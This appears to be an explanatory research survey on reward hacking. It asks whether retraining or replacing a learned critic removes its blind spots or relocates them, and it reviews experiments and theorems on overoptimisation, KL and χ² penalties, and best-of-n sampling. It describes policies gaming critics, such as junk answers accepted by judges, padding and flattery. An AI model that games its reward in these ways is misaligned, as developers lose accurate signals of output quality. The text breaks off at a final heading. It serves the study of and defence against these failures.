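# Does replacing a learned reward model remove its blind spots or move them?

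## Learned critics, blind spots and the claim that they only move

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an AI system by scoring what it does. The system, which researchers call the policy, produces outputs; each output gets a number, the reward; and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. In chess the rules supply the reward. Nobody has such a rule for how good an essay is, or a piece of advice to a patient. Developers would like to train on the true reward, meaning how good an output really is by the standard people intend, but they usually cannot compute it. They train on a proxy reward in its place, and very often the proxy comes from a second trained model, a learned critic. (In "actor-critic" methods the word "critic" has another sense, a model that estimates future reward. That sense plays no part here.)

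Learned critics make mistakes, and a policy trained against a critic tends to exploit them. If a critic overrates long answers, the policy drifts towards long answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when such errors raise the proxy reward while the true reward stays flat or falls. Developers who notice it usually retrain the critic on examples of the failure, replace it, or add another critic alongside it. Some people expect each of these repairs to leave less to exploit, while others expect the errors to reappear where nobody has looked.

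### Fitting a critic and training on its score

The best-known kind of learned critic is the preference reward model. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a neural network learns to give the chosen response the higher score. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links the scores to the choices. In the notation of Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, the probability that people prefer response y⁺ to response y⁻, given prompt x, is

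P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the critic's score, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting the critic means adjusting the network to minimize the average of −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) over all the annotated pairs. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives this loss. A pair adds little to it if the critic scored the response people chose well above the other one, and a lot if the critic scored it well below.

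The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the comparisons therefore fix the reward only up to a shift for each prompt. They also describe a more troublesome ambiguity, in which many different reward functions explain the same choices and a larger sample does not by itself settle which one is right. If the better answer in the data was nearly always the longer one too, a critic that rewards length fits the choices about as well as one that rewards content.

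Once the critic exists, the policy trains on its scores. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt and the critic scores all of them. Each response's advantage is its score minus the mean score of its group, so the true reward does not enter the calculation. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

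Many set-ups also subtract a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the original one. The policy then maximises the average score minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimum has a closed form, which Lamparth and colleagues use throughout their analysis:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

A response's new probability π is its original probability π₀ times a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With β = 1, a response that the critic overrates by three points ends up about twenty times as likely, relative to the others, as it would be under an accurate score. A larger β reduces the effect of mistaken and deserved points equally.

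Preference models no longer dominate training. Baldo and colleagues note that the standard reward for mathematics and code now comes from a verifier, a program or model that checks an output against a known answer or a test. For open-ended tasks, many developers use a rubric, a written list of criteria, and a judge model checks the output against it. Baldo and colleagues still see a place for preference models where the criteria for quality are hard to write down. But a judge model is also a learned critic, so the question of whether repairs remove blind spots or only move them applies to it too.

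### Why training finds the errors

Selection is part of the explanation. A critic's score can be treated as the true reward plus an error. The highest-scoring outputs will include good ones, but also mediocre ones with a large error in their favour. Erring equally often in both directions does not help much, because training discards the outputs the critic underrates and keeps the ones it overrates.

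The remaining blind spots come from drift. A critic learns from a fixed collection of responses, but as the policy changes, it starts to write responses unlike any in that collection. Casper and colleagues, in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), observe that a critic is typically inaccurate away from its training data, which is "precisely where the policy will learn to go". In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write that the proxy reward and real quality usually rise together early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of responses that the critic's data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score. The stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls is called overoptimisation.

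This is easy to see in video games, because the game's own score can serve as the true reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a result by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained a new agent from scratch against a frozen, fully trained reward model for an Atari game. The agent's reward from the model kept rising while its actual game score plummeted.

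### Blind spots and what a new critic can do to them

To ask whether errors vanish or move, one has to say what would be moving. Write C(y) for the critic's score of an output y and R(y) for its true reward. Choose a threshold s for a high score and a threshold t for a low true reward. The critic's blind spot is then the set

{ y : C(y) > s and R(y) < t }.

An exploit is a kind of output in this set that the policy, or somebody's search, has actually found.

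Sensible thresholds depend on the critic. Bukharin and colleagues use nearly this definition in their simulations, where a larger "gold" model stands in for the true reward. Under their strict criterion, an attack succeeds if the critic scores the response above its average for the original policy's responses while the gold model scores it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Measuring "high" against each critic's own average matters when comparing two critics, because Bradley-Terry scores have no common zero.

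Now let a developer change the critic. Call the blind spot before the change Old and the blind spot afterwards New. Old ∖ New contains the outputs that used to score too well and no longer do. New ∖ Old contains the outputs that only the new critic overrates. Four results are possible:

| Result | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Persistence | Old ∖ New and New ∖ Old are both empty: the two critics overrate the same outputs |
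| Relocation | Neither difference is empty: some gaps close and others open |
| Reduction | Less harm remains; in the plainest case New ∖ Old is empty and Old ∖ New is not |
| Removal | New contains nothing that the policy can reach |

These are pure cases, and a real repair can mix them. Part of a blind spot may persist while another part relocates, and a relocated blind spot may do less harm than the old one did. Lamparth and colleagues use a similar scheme for repairs that target a single bias, such as a preference for long answers. They check whether the trained policy's true reward rose and whether some other unwanted feature shifted. They call it successful mitigation if the reward rises and no other feature shifts, and bias substitution if another feature shifts and the reward doesn't rise. They produced a case of substitution in which a length penalty shortened a chatbot's answers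 as intended but left it overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. If the reward rises and another feature also shifts, they call it contaminated success, which is relocation and reduction together. They argue that earlier definitions of reward hacking took the proxy as given, and so could not be used to distinguish a bias that had disappeared from one that had moved.

The table's last row and much of the dispute depend on the word "reach". A critic may have a huge blind spot that never matters because the policy never writes anything that falls inside it. Leike and colleagues made this point about adversarial inputs. Someone attacking an image classifier can usually feed it any picture, whereas an agent has to bring about the misleading observation in its own environment.

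Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured which of a judge's flaws training exploits. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging its answers. Such judges sometimes mark junk as correct, and one accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems. Before each run, they measured how often the small model produced each of 14 junk patterns and how often the judge accepted it, then multiplied the two rates. In their main experiments, 12 runs ended with the model exploiting the judge, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest product was the first to spread. Ranking the patterns by the judge's error rate alone identified the right one in only six of those runs.

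The policy rarely produced any of the 14 patterns without help. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the base model matched one, and control runs on the unmodified set-up showed no exploitation within 300 training steps. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning before exploitation appeared. Their result therefore concerns which loophole comes to dominate when the policy can already find several, and it gives little evidence about how often ordinary training leads a policy to find one. How readily the policy produces each pattern also changes during training. In four runs, they planted two patterns and made the one that the judge accepted more readily the rarer of the two. The more common pattern spread first every time, but in three of the four runs the initially rarer one had replaced it by the end.

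Counting exploits is a poor way to measure harm. Ten exploits that each add a needless sentence may do less harm than one that gets the critic to accept a wrong drug dose. Frequency also matters, and Baldo and colleagues remark that a reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless, but a model that opens most of its replies that way has a problem. A workable measure of harm is the average true reward the policy loses, which accounts for how bad each bad output is and how often it occurs. By that measure, a new critic can have more exploits than the old one and still be an improvement.

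### Three answers, two critics

Suppose a user asks a question and the policy can give three answers. One is correct and plain, one is padded with filler, and one flatters the user. The true rewards and the scores from two critics are:

| Answer | True reward | Critic A | Critic B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and plain | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Padded | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Flattering | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The padded answer scores highest under critic A. A developer notices the padding and switches to critic B, which gives the padded answer only 5 points. This fixes the padding problem, but the flattering answer now wins with 9 points, and it is worse than the padded one.

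If a score above 8 counts as high and a true reward below 5 counts as low, critic A's blind spot is { padded } and critic B's is { flattering }. Old ∖ New contains the padded answer, New ∖ Old contains the flattering one, and the two blind spots don't overlap, so this is a case of relocation. The number of exploits stays at one, but the loss against the best answer grows from 4 points to 5.

Training with a KL penalty has a similar but weaker effect. If the three answers start out equally likely, the average true reward is 5. With β = 1, training on critic A raises the average score from 7.3 to 8.6 and makes the padded answer 84% likely, while the average true reward drops to 4.4. Training on critic B from the same start raises its average score from 7.0 to 8.7 and lowers the average true reward to 3.6. Judged by the scores alone, training on B would seem to have gone slightly better.

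Small changes to the numbers produce the other results. If retraining had only lowered critic A's score for the padded answer from 9 to 8.5, the blind spot would have persisted. If the flattering answer were really worth 4.5, the switch to B would still have moved the error, but it would also have reduced the loss from 4 points to 3.5. A critic with scores of 7, 5 and 6 would rank the plain answer first and have no blind spot among the three. And if the policy never flatters, critic B is already good enough, because the plain answer outscores the padded one by 7 to 5. B's blind spot for the flattering answer would then have no effect until a later policy started to produce that answer.

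### What people claim about repair

Leike and colleagues were cautiously hopeful in 2018, writing that exploitation of a flawed reward is solvable in principle by improving the reward model. They argued that if any acceptable behaviour exists, then some reward function makes it optimal, namely one that rewards only acceptable behaviour. They acknowledged that this leaves open whether a network can represent such a function, learn it from a feasible amount of data, and generalise correctly. They considered whether the problem can be solved in practice "arguably one of the biggest open questions". Their main practical suggestion was to keep collecting human feedback while the policy trains, so that people can correct a loophole once the agent has found it.

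Leike, by then at Anthropic, returned to the subject in a January 2026 post titled *Alignment is not solved*. He thinks that for some areas of alignment research one could write a rubric, optimise against it and refine it again until it is "sufficiently hard to hack". That is a lower standard than an error-free critic, and closer to removing the blind spots within the policy's reach. He also concedes that he and his colleagues have made little progress on hard tasks with fuzzy standards of success, where a learned critic is most needed. In a 2023 paper, Casper and colleagues were more pessimistic. They divided the problems of training on human feedback into tractable and fundamental ones, and classed the hacking of imperfect proxies as fundamental.

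Eliezer Yudkowsky makes an older argument for pessimism in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. If an optimiser rates option X highest and its designers add a penalty that rules X out, the next-best option may well be X′, the option most like X that escapes the penalty. In his example, an AI with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin, so the programmers penalise heroin. It turns to cocaine, so they penalise a list of drugs. It then sets out to invent a drug that is not on the list, then to have an outside system administer the heroin, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily.

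On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives three preconditions for this pattern. The AI must be running a search in which whatever led it to X also leads it to X's neighbours. The domain must be too rich for anybody to list those neighbours. And the AI must lack an exact specification of what people value. Chess fails the last condition, since a program can identify a won position exactly and nobody has to keep patching its definition of winning. Training a chatbot against a preference model seems to meet all three. In Yudkowsky's account, most of the patches hold for a while, and trouble returns when the AI becomes more capable and finds new options. In the terms used above, the blind spot was there from the start, and the policy later became able to reach it.

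Lyu and colleagues in effect ran a small test of this idea. In four runs, they blocked one junk pattern by rule, as a patch would, and predicted in advance which pattern the policy would exploit instead. They were right in three. Exploitation did move to another pattern, but they predicted which one by multiplying how often the policy wrote a pattern by how often the judge accepted it, without considering similarity to the blocked pattern.

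Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in the comments that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise something subject to a list of ad hoc exceptions, which looks doomed for many reasons. A retrained critic differs a little from such a list because it is supposed to generalise. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a forum post, illustrates this idea with a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owners forbid breaking white vases, and it breaks a blue one, then a red one. Instead of obeying each ban literally, the robot could treat the bans as examples and infer that it should not break vases.

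Much depends on whether such inference works. A commenter on the post argued that it should, because neural networks tend to fit simple rules before complicated ones, and "no broken vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this holds only if the rule people want is also the simple one. If humans give reward by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits the data is that button presses are what matter. The same doubt applies to a critic that developers retrain on examples of padding. It may learn to penalise everything that wastes the reader's time, or only the phrases in the examples.

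Wang and colleagues also worry about how the critic and the policy affect each other over many rounds of training. A critic reduces a many-sided human judgement to one number, so some good and bad outputs must receive the same score, and optimisation pushes the policy towards the bad ones whenever they are easier to produce. When developers then revise the critic and train again, critic and policy adapt to each other, "often converging on shared blind spots rather than eliminating them". In those cases the blind spots would persist rather than keep moving, though Wang and colleagues claim only that this happens often. They also cite work in which refreshing the reward model did reduce overoptimisation under some conditions.

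Critics can share errors even when nobody has trained them in a loop. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with judge models deciding which answers earned reward. Four judges from four laboratories all doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Constantinople for the Ottoman Empire. With the judges on their strictest setting, a Llama model trained with any one of them declined to answer 89% to 98% of the questions about such capitals that it had known before training. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five judges did no better. Strictly, this error is the opposite of a blind spot, because the judges marked down good outputs rather than marking up bad ones. Still,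 replacing one of these judges with another would have changed very little.

The claim that blind spots only move can mean two things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The weak version is that using a new critic does not prove the blind spots are gone. The strong version is that blind spots always move and never shrink.

The weak claim follows almost directly from the definitions. Showing that the old exploit no longer scores well identifies one member of Old ∖ New but leaves New ∖ Old unexamined. Better accuracy on a test set doesn't rule out new blind spots either. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on a static test, 97.9% against 93.3%, but it accepted the lone "{" on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited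 the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

The strong claim needs much more support, since one well-measured case of shrinking harm would refute it. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, come close to asserting it. They call reward hacking a structural equilibrium rather than a correctable bug, and say each fix tends to cause new gaming along unmonitored dimensions. Their theorem shows that an agent under incomplete evaluation falls short of an ideal agent, but not that the shortfall stays the same size as the evaluation improves. On the wider question, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that a proxy must meet a very strong condition to guarantee that optimising it never does damage, but other theorems guarantee improvement when the error or the optimisation is limited.

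Some experiments count against the strong claim. After two rounds of retraining on adversarial examples, Bukharin and colleagues found that their attack no longer worked on the critic, and policies could train on the repaired critics for three times as many steps before hacking appeared. Another attack might still have succeeded. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) reports a mixed result for rubrics that a language model extends whenever an adversary finds an answer that scores too well. When the adversary found such an answer, it outscored the better answer by 0.40 on average. Each added criterion cut that lead by 0.23 on average, but a strong adversary kept finding new loopholes.

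## What has been proved about optimising an imperfect reward

Experiments test particular critics, so they cannot settle whether every replacement critic must have blind spots. A proof can settle this for a whole class of critics if its assumptions hold. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues comes closest to supporting the pessimistic view that every replacement must have them. Other theorems limit the harm from optimising against an imperfect critic, and most of those limits tighten as the critic improves.

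### When two rewards rank policies in opposite orders

Let J_C(π) and J_R(π) be the average totals that a policy π earns under the proxy reward C and the true reward R. Skalse and colleagues call the pair hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J_C(π) < J_C(π′) and J_R(π) > J_R(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if the set of policies contains a π and a π′ such that moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If the set contains no such policies, the pair is unhackable, and training that raises the proxy reward can never lower the true reward. An unhackable proxy may still give equal scores to policies with different true rewards.

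Their example is a robot that cleans any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true value of each clean room is one point. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less.

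The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads, which earns half a point on average under both the proxy and the true reward. Another robot always cleans the kitchen, which earns nothing on the proxy but is worth a full point. The first robot scores higher on the proxy even though its work is worth less. Language models also sample their words at random, so this case matters more than the one with fixed choices.

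The general argument depends on a way of writing the return. The setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves through states s by taking actions a, and a reward k steps ahead counts for only γ^k of its value, with γ below 1. The visit count F^π(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, discounted in the same way. A policy's return is the inner product of the reward and the visit counts:

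J_R(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F^π(s, a) = ⟨R, F^π⟩, summing over all states and actions.

Each policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward is a linear function on that space. The points with equal return under one reward form a flat surface, and these surfaces are all parallel. If the surfaces of C cut across those of R, some small step from any point raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. If the surfaces of C and R are parallel, the two returns increase in either opposite directions or the same direction. The pair of rewards is hackable if the directions are opposite. If they are the same, both rewards give every pair of policies the same order.

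The small step must end at a policy in the set. It does if the set contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy sufficiently close to it. This gives the theorem that, on any policy set containing an open set, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return. Excluding bad policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the set of policies within some margin of the best proxy return contains an open set. So does the set of nearly deterministic policies.

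*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives another proof, which compares the gradients of the two returns at each policy. The returns conflict unless their gradients point in the same direction. This proof does not require the returns to be linear, so it also covers agents that plan with a slightly wrong model of their environment.

By contrast, Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward and almost any finite set of policies, there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy whose ranking differs from the true one. Their proof gradually deforms the true reward into its negative. Every strict preference between two policies must eventually reverse, and just before the first reversal those two policies tie. The reward at that moment is the proxy, because it ties some policies that the true reward ranks differently but puts none in the wrong order.

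*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that the original statement needed, which is that the visit counts must not all lie on a single line. With one state and two actions, for example, a policy is a probability p of taking the first action, so the visit counts all lie on a line. The return under any reward rises with p, falls with p or stays constant. A non-trivial proxy therefore either agrees with the true reward about every pair of policies or reverses every pair. The condition is easy to meet in practice, and the correction leaves the main conclusions of Skalse and colleagues intact. Even so, the finite result gives developers little practical help, because the construction starts from the true reward, which they don't have.

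Neither theorem exactly covers a neural network. Its weights can vary continuously, so it can express infinitely many policies, but it has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so those policies need not contain an open set. For infinite sets that contain no open set, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an unhackable proxy and one that does not.

### One state, three actions

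A small example shows how much the theorem leaves open. An agent makes a single choice among actions a, b and c, and a developer replaces an old critic with a new one:

| Action | True reward | Old critic | New critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The old critic and the true reward are a hackable pair, because switching from always choosing b to always choosing c raises the old critic's score from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 0.5 to 0. Yet a is the best action under both rewards, so a policy that fully maximises the old critic's score also maximises the true reward.

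The true reward may also never fall during training. If the three actions start out equally likely, the true reward of the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β starts at 0.5, reaches 0.60 at β = 1, and keeps rising towards 1 as β shrinks. If a instead starts at 2%, with b and c at 49% each, the true reward starts at 0.265, falls to 0.20 at β = 0.5, and then recovers to 0.86 at β = 0.1. Both cases use the same pair of rewards, so whether hacking happens here depends only on the starting policy.

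The new critic ranks all three actions correctly, and its only error is scoring *c* 0.1 too high. It is still hackable, because a policy can mix actions. Choosing *a* 47% of the time and *c* otherwise has a true reward of 0.47, less than the 0.5 from always choosing *b*, but the new critic scores the mixture at 0.523 and *b* at 0.5. The theorem applies to every new critic that is not an exact rescaling of the true reward, however accurate it is.

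For the same reason, the theorem does not measure the size of the harm. When the old critic ranks two policies in the wrong order, their true rewards can differ by up to 0.75. An even mix of a and b compared with always choosing c comes close to that limit. For the new critic, the difference is at most 0.056. Both critics are "hackable", but the switch removes more than nine tenths of the worst possible loss. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a new critic is no proof of safety, but not the stronger claim that replacing a critic only moves its errors.

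The corollary about good policies has the same limitation. If the agent must choose a at least 99% of the time, the old critic still ranks some policies wrongly. It scores a policy that chooses c the other 1% of the time above one that chooses b, but this mistake now reduces the expected true reward by 0.005.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge most of this, describing their definition as arguably too strict and writing that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". One difficulty is that the definition treats the two rewards symmetrically, so it counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as a conflict, even where training would never find it. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They suggest that later work should weight conflicts by how likely they are to arise in training. They still conclude that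 learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them only to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating that policy before deployment.

One way to bring size back in is to ignore small conflicts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for errors in an agent's model of the world, counting a conflict only if both returns differ by more than ε. The central step carries over to rewards. Suppose J_R(π) exceeds J_R(π′) by more than ε, while J_C(π′) exceeds J_C(π) by more than ε. Adding the two inequalities gives

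[J_R(π) − J_C(π)] + [J_C(π′) − J_R(π′)] > 2ε.

If the two returns never differ by more than B for any policy, each bracket is at most B, so ε must be smaller than B. A critic that is nearly right on every output therefore cannot produce a large conflict. This condition is hard to meet because critics are often accurate on ordinary outputs and badly wrong on strange ones.

### Staying close to a reference policy

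Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require the proxy reward to be accurate only where the developer has reason to expect it. It must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy π₀, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Hacking then occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than π₀. This definition excludes mediocre results and the optimisation of a reward that never had any relation to the goal.

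Let ρ be the correlation, and let σ_R and σ_C be the standard deviations of the two rewards, all measured under π₀. Their main theorem bounds the true gain from below:

[J_R(π) − J_R(π₀)] / σ_R ≥ (1/ρ) · { [J_C(π) − J_C(π₀)] / σ_C − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) }.

Here J is an average per step, and χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from π₀. For each combination of state and action, the share of time the new policy spends on it is squared and divided by the share under π₀, and χ² is the sum of these values minus 1. The theorem requires ρ to be positive and the new policy to do nothing that π₀ would never do. The true gain is then at least the proxy's gain minus a penalty for distance, which is smaller for a better-correlated critic.

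In the three-action example, a better critic strengthens this guarantee. Suppose π₀ chooses each action a third of the time. The old critic then has a correlation of 0.5 with the true reward. For a policy that always chooses action a, χ² is 2 and the guaranteed gain is exactly zero, although the real gain is 0.5. For the milder policy at β = 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.04 and the real gain is 0.10. The new critic has a correlation of 0.998, which raises the guaranteed gain from always choosing a to 0.48, with no change to the policy.

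If the right-hand side rises above zero, the true reward must have risen too. The theorem does not guarantee that training will produce a gain, and Laidlaw and colleagues show separately that a general guarantee of improvement is hard to get.

To use the bound, a developer must estimate ρ from true scores for a sample of the reference policy's outputs. A blind spot that π₀ enters once in a million outputs will rarely appear in such a sample. If training then makes the policy produce that output every time, χ² is about a million and the bound is useless. The guarantee covers rare blind spots only because the χ² term heavily penalises policies that enter them.

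Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea by subtracting a penalty based on χ² during training. In a traffic simulator, for example, the proxy is average speed and the true reward depends on commuting time. Without a penalty, the automated cars learned to block the on-ramp, which let traffic already on the motorway move faster. For the chatbot, they used a larger reward model as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the traffic and glucose figures in thousands.

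| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five tasks, optimising the proxy without a penalty led to hacking, and adding the penalty turned a loss into a gain. These results use the best penalty strength, which would be harder for a developer to find without the true reward. The penalty nearly closed the gap to the last column in insulin dosing but recovered little of the possible gain in the pandemic task.

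The more common penalty, which compares the two policies' choices in each state, brought essentially no improvement in the pandemic and insulin tasks. Slightly lower insulin doses add up to very different glucose levels over a long run, but a penalty on individual choices stays small because each dose barely changes. For chatbots that write one reply, the two ways of measuring distance are equivalent.

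None of these runs changed the proxy. Its blind spots persisted, and the penalty kept the policy out of them.

### Rare, enormous errors

Language-model training usually penalises KL divergence, which grows more slowly than χ² when a policy starts to favour very unusual outputs. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a KL penalty is enough to ensure a good outcome. They write the proxy as the true reward plus an error, and show that the answer depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. An error is light-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls at least exponentially fast, as it does for a normal distribution. It is heavy-tailed if that probability falls more slowly than any exponential, as it does for the distributions economists use for wealth.

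Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy in KL divergence. The construction leaves nearly all of the reference policy's behaviour unchanged and makes a few vastly overrated outputs slightly more likely.

Suppose that the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. An error above a million then normally happens once in 10¹⁸ outputs. If the new policy produces one in every 100,000 outputs, the average proxy reward rises by at least 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.0003, because the policy behaves as before in the other 99,999 cases, and the true reward hardly changes for the same reason. If the tail were exponential, the same rise in the proxy would require a divergence of about 10.

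The χ² measure, by contrast, is about 100 million in the same heavy-tailed case, so the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues propose would rule this policy out. Kwa and colleagues leave open whether some other penalty would guarantee good outcomes. They point out that applying the KL penalty to the states a policy visits, rather than to its individual choices, would not remove the weakness.

Their positive theorem assumes that the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and that the true reward has no upper limit. Under these assumptions, weakening the KL penalty increases the optimal policy's true reward without bound, so optimising harder helps even though the critic still makes errors. The same contrast between light and heavy tails holds, under slightly stronger assumptions, when optimisation is modelled as conditioning on a very high proxy score. In that model,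 heavy-tailed error makes the average true reward of the selected outputs fall back to where it started.

The most doubtful assumption is independence, which means that knowing how good an answer is doesn't help predict how badly the critic misjudges it. A critic that overrates flattery violates independence if flattering answers tend to be worse, and many known failures of critics follow this pattern. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice, and that several natural ways of relaxing it make the theorem false.

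They also examined two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model appeared light-tailed. They then used an optimisation method to search for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, too little to make exploiting them worthwhile. Scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are also light-tailed but do not prove it, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

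The heavy-tailed result shows that harmful policies exist close to the reference policy. Whether training reaches one depends on the training process, and Kwa and colleagues expect that in many runs the divergence would grow instead of shrinking towards zero. Their results still imply that checking a new critic's average accuracy is not enough. A critic with a smaller average error but a heavier tail could be worse to optimise than the one it replaces. Capping the score is a simple way to remove the tail, but it also discards real differences among the very best outputs.

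### Best-of-n as n grows

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one the critic scores highest. It involves no training, which makes it easier to analyse. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the critic's quality by e², its mean squared error on outputs from the reference policy. They measure success by regret, which is how much true reward the method loses against some good comparison policy. With K for the average factor by which the comparison policy raises the probability of the outputs it produces, and with rewards between 0 and 1, their bound for large enough n has the form

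regret ≲ K · log(1/e) / n + √(n · e²).

As n grows, the first term falls because the sample is more likely to contain a good output, while the second rises because the sample is also more likely to contain an overrated one. Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any output by at most n, so it can multiply the mean squared error by at most n. The typical size of the error is the square root of this, so it grows by a factor of at most √n.

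With e = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 at n = 100 and reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, at n = 10,000. Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n does lose about this much in some cases, so a tighter proof would not remove the growth.

Under this bound, a new critic with half the error allows four times as many draws for the same risk. If the developer picks the best n each time, the upper limit on regret shrinks in proportion to e^(2/3), so halving the error cuts it by 37%. Both results describe the worst case and assume that e² is still a fair summary of the new critic's errors. Regret cannot be ruled out unless the critic has no error, because for any selection method there are cases in which regret is at least ¼ · √(K · e²).

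Best-of-n does not reach the floor, but Huang and colleagues designed a method that does, up to a constant factor. Best-of-n always takes the output with the top score, whereas their method samples outputs with probability proportional to how far the score exceeds a threshold and never selects outputs that score below it. A separate setting controls how strongly the method relies on the critic, and for a fixed setting the guarantee does not get worse as n grows. In tests on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while that of the new method held steady.

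In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that average true reward is often the wrong measure, because people supply comparisons rather than numerical scores. They instead use the win rate, which is the probability that the chosen output beats one from the reference policy. They measure the critic's error by δ, roughly the share of pairs that it puts in the wrong order. Judged by win rate, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method, up to a logarithmic factor.

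Best-of-n sampling still leads to reward hacking when n is too large, because the bound contains an error term of roughly n · δ. Sriraman and Block fix this by choosing at random from the top 1/M of the sample instead of keeping the top output. With n = 1,000 and M = 10, that means choosing one of the best 100. The error term is then M · δ, however large n becomes.

The win rate does not measure how much worse the losing reply is, which matters for blind spots. A reply slightly worse than the alternative and one that recommends a lethal dose both count as one loss. Sriraman and Block show that a small δ does not guarantee a small drop in average true reward. Their result therefore suits tasks where all failures are about equally bad, but is of little use for assessing the risk of rare disasters.

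*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Ray Chowdhury, 2026) describes a third method in which randomness helps. The method adds random noise to each score before picking the highest, originally to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the critic. As n grows, the result approaches the KL-penalised optimum, with the noise scale ν in place of β. If the critic's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the average overrating of the chosen output levels off at s²/ν, whereas under plain best-of-n it keeps growing. Halving s would cut that limit to a quarter. However, a normal distribution is light-tailed, so the calculation excludes the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues found most dangerous.

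### A repair that provably works

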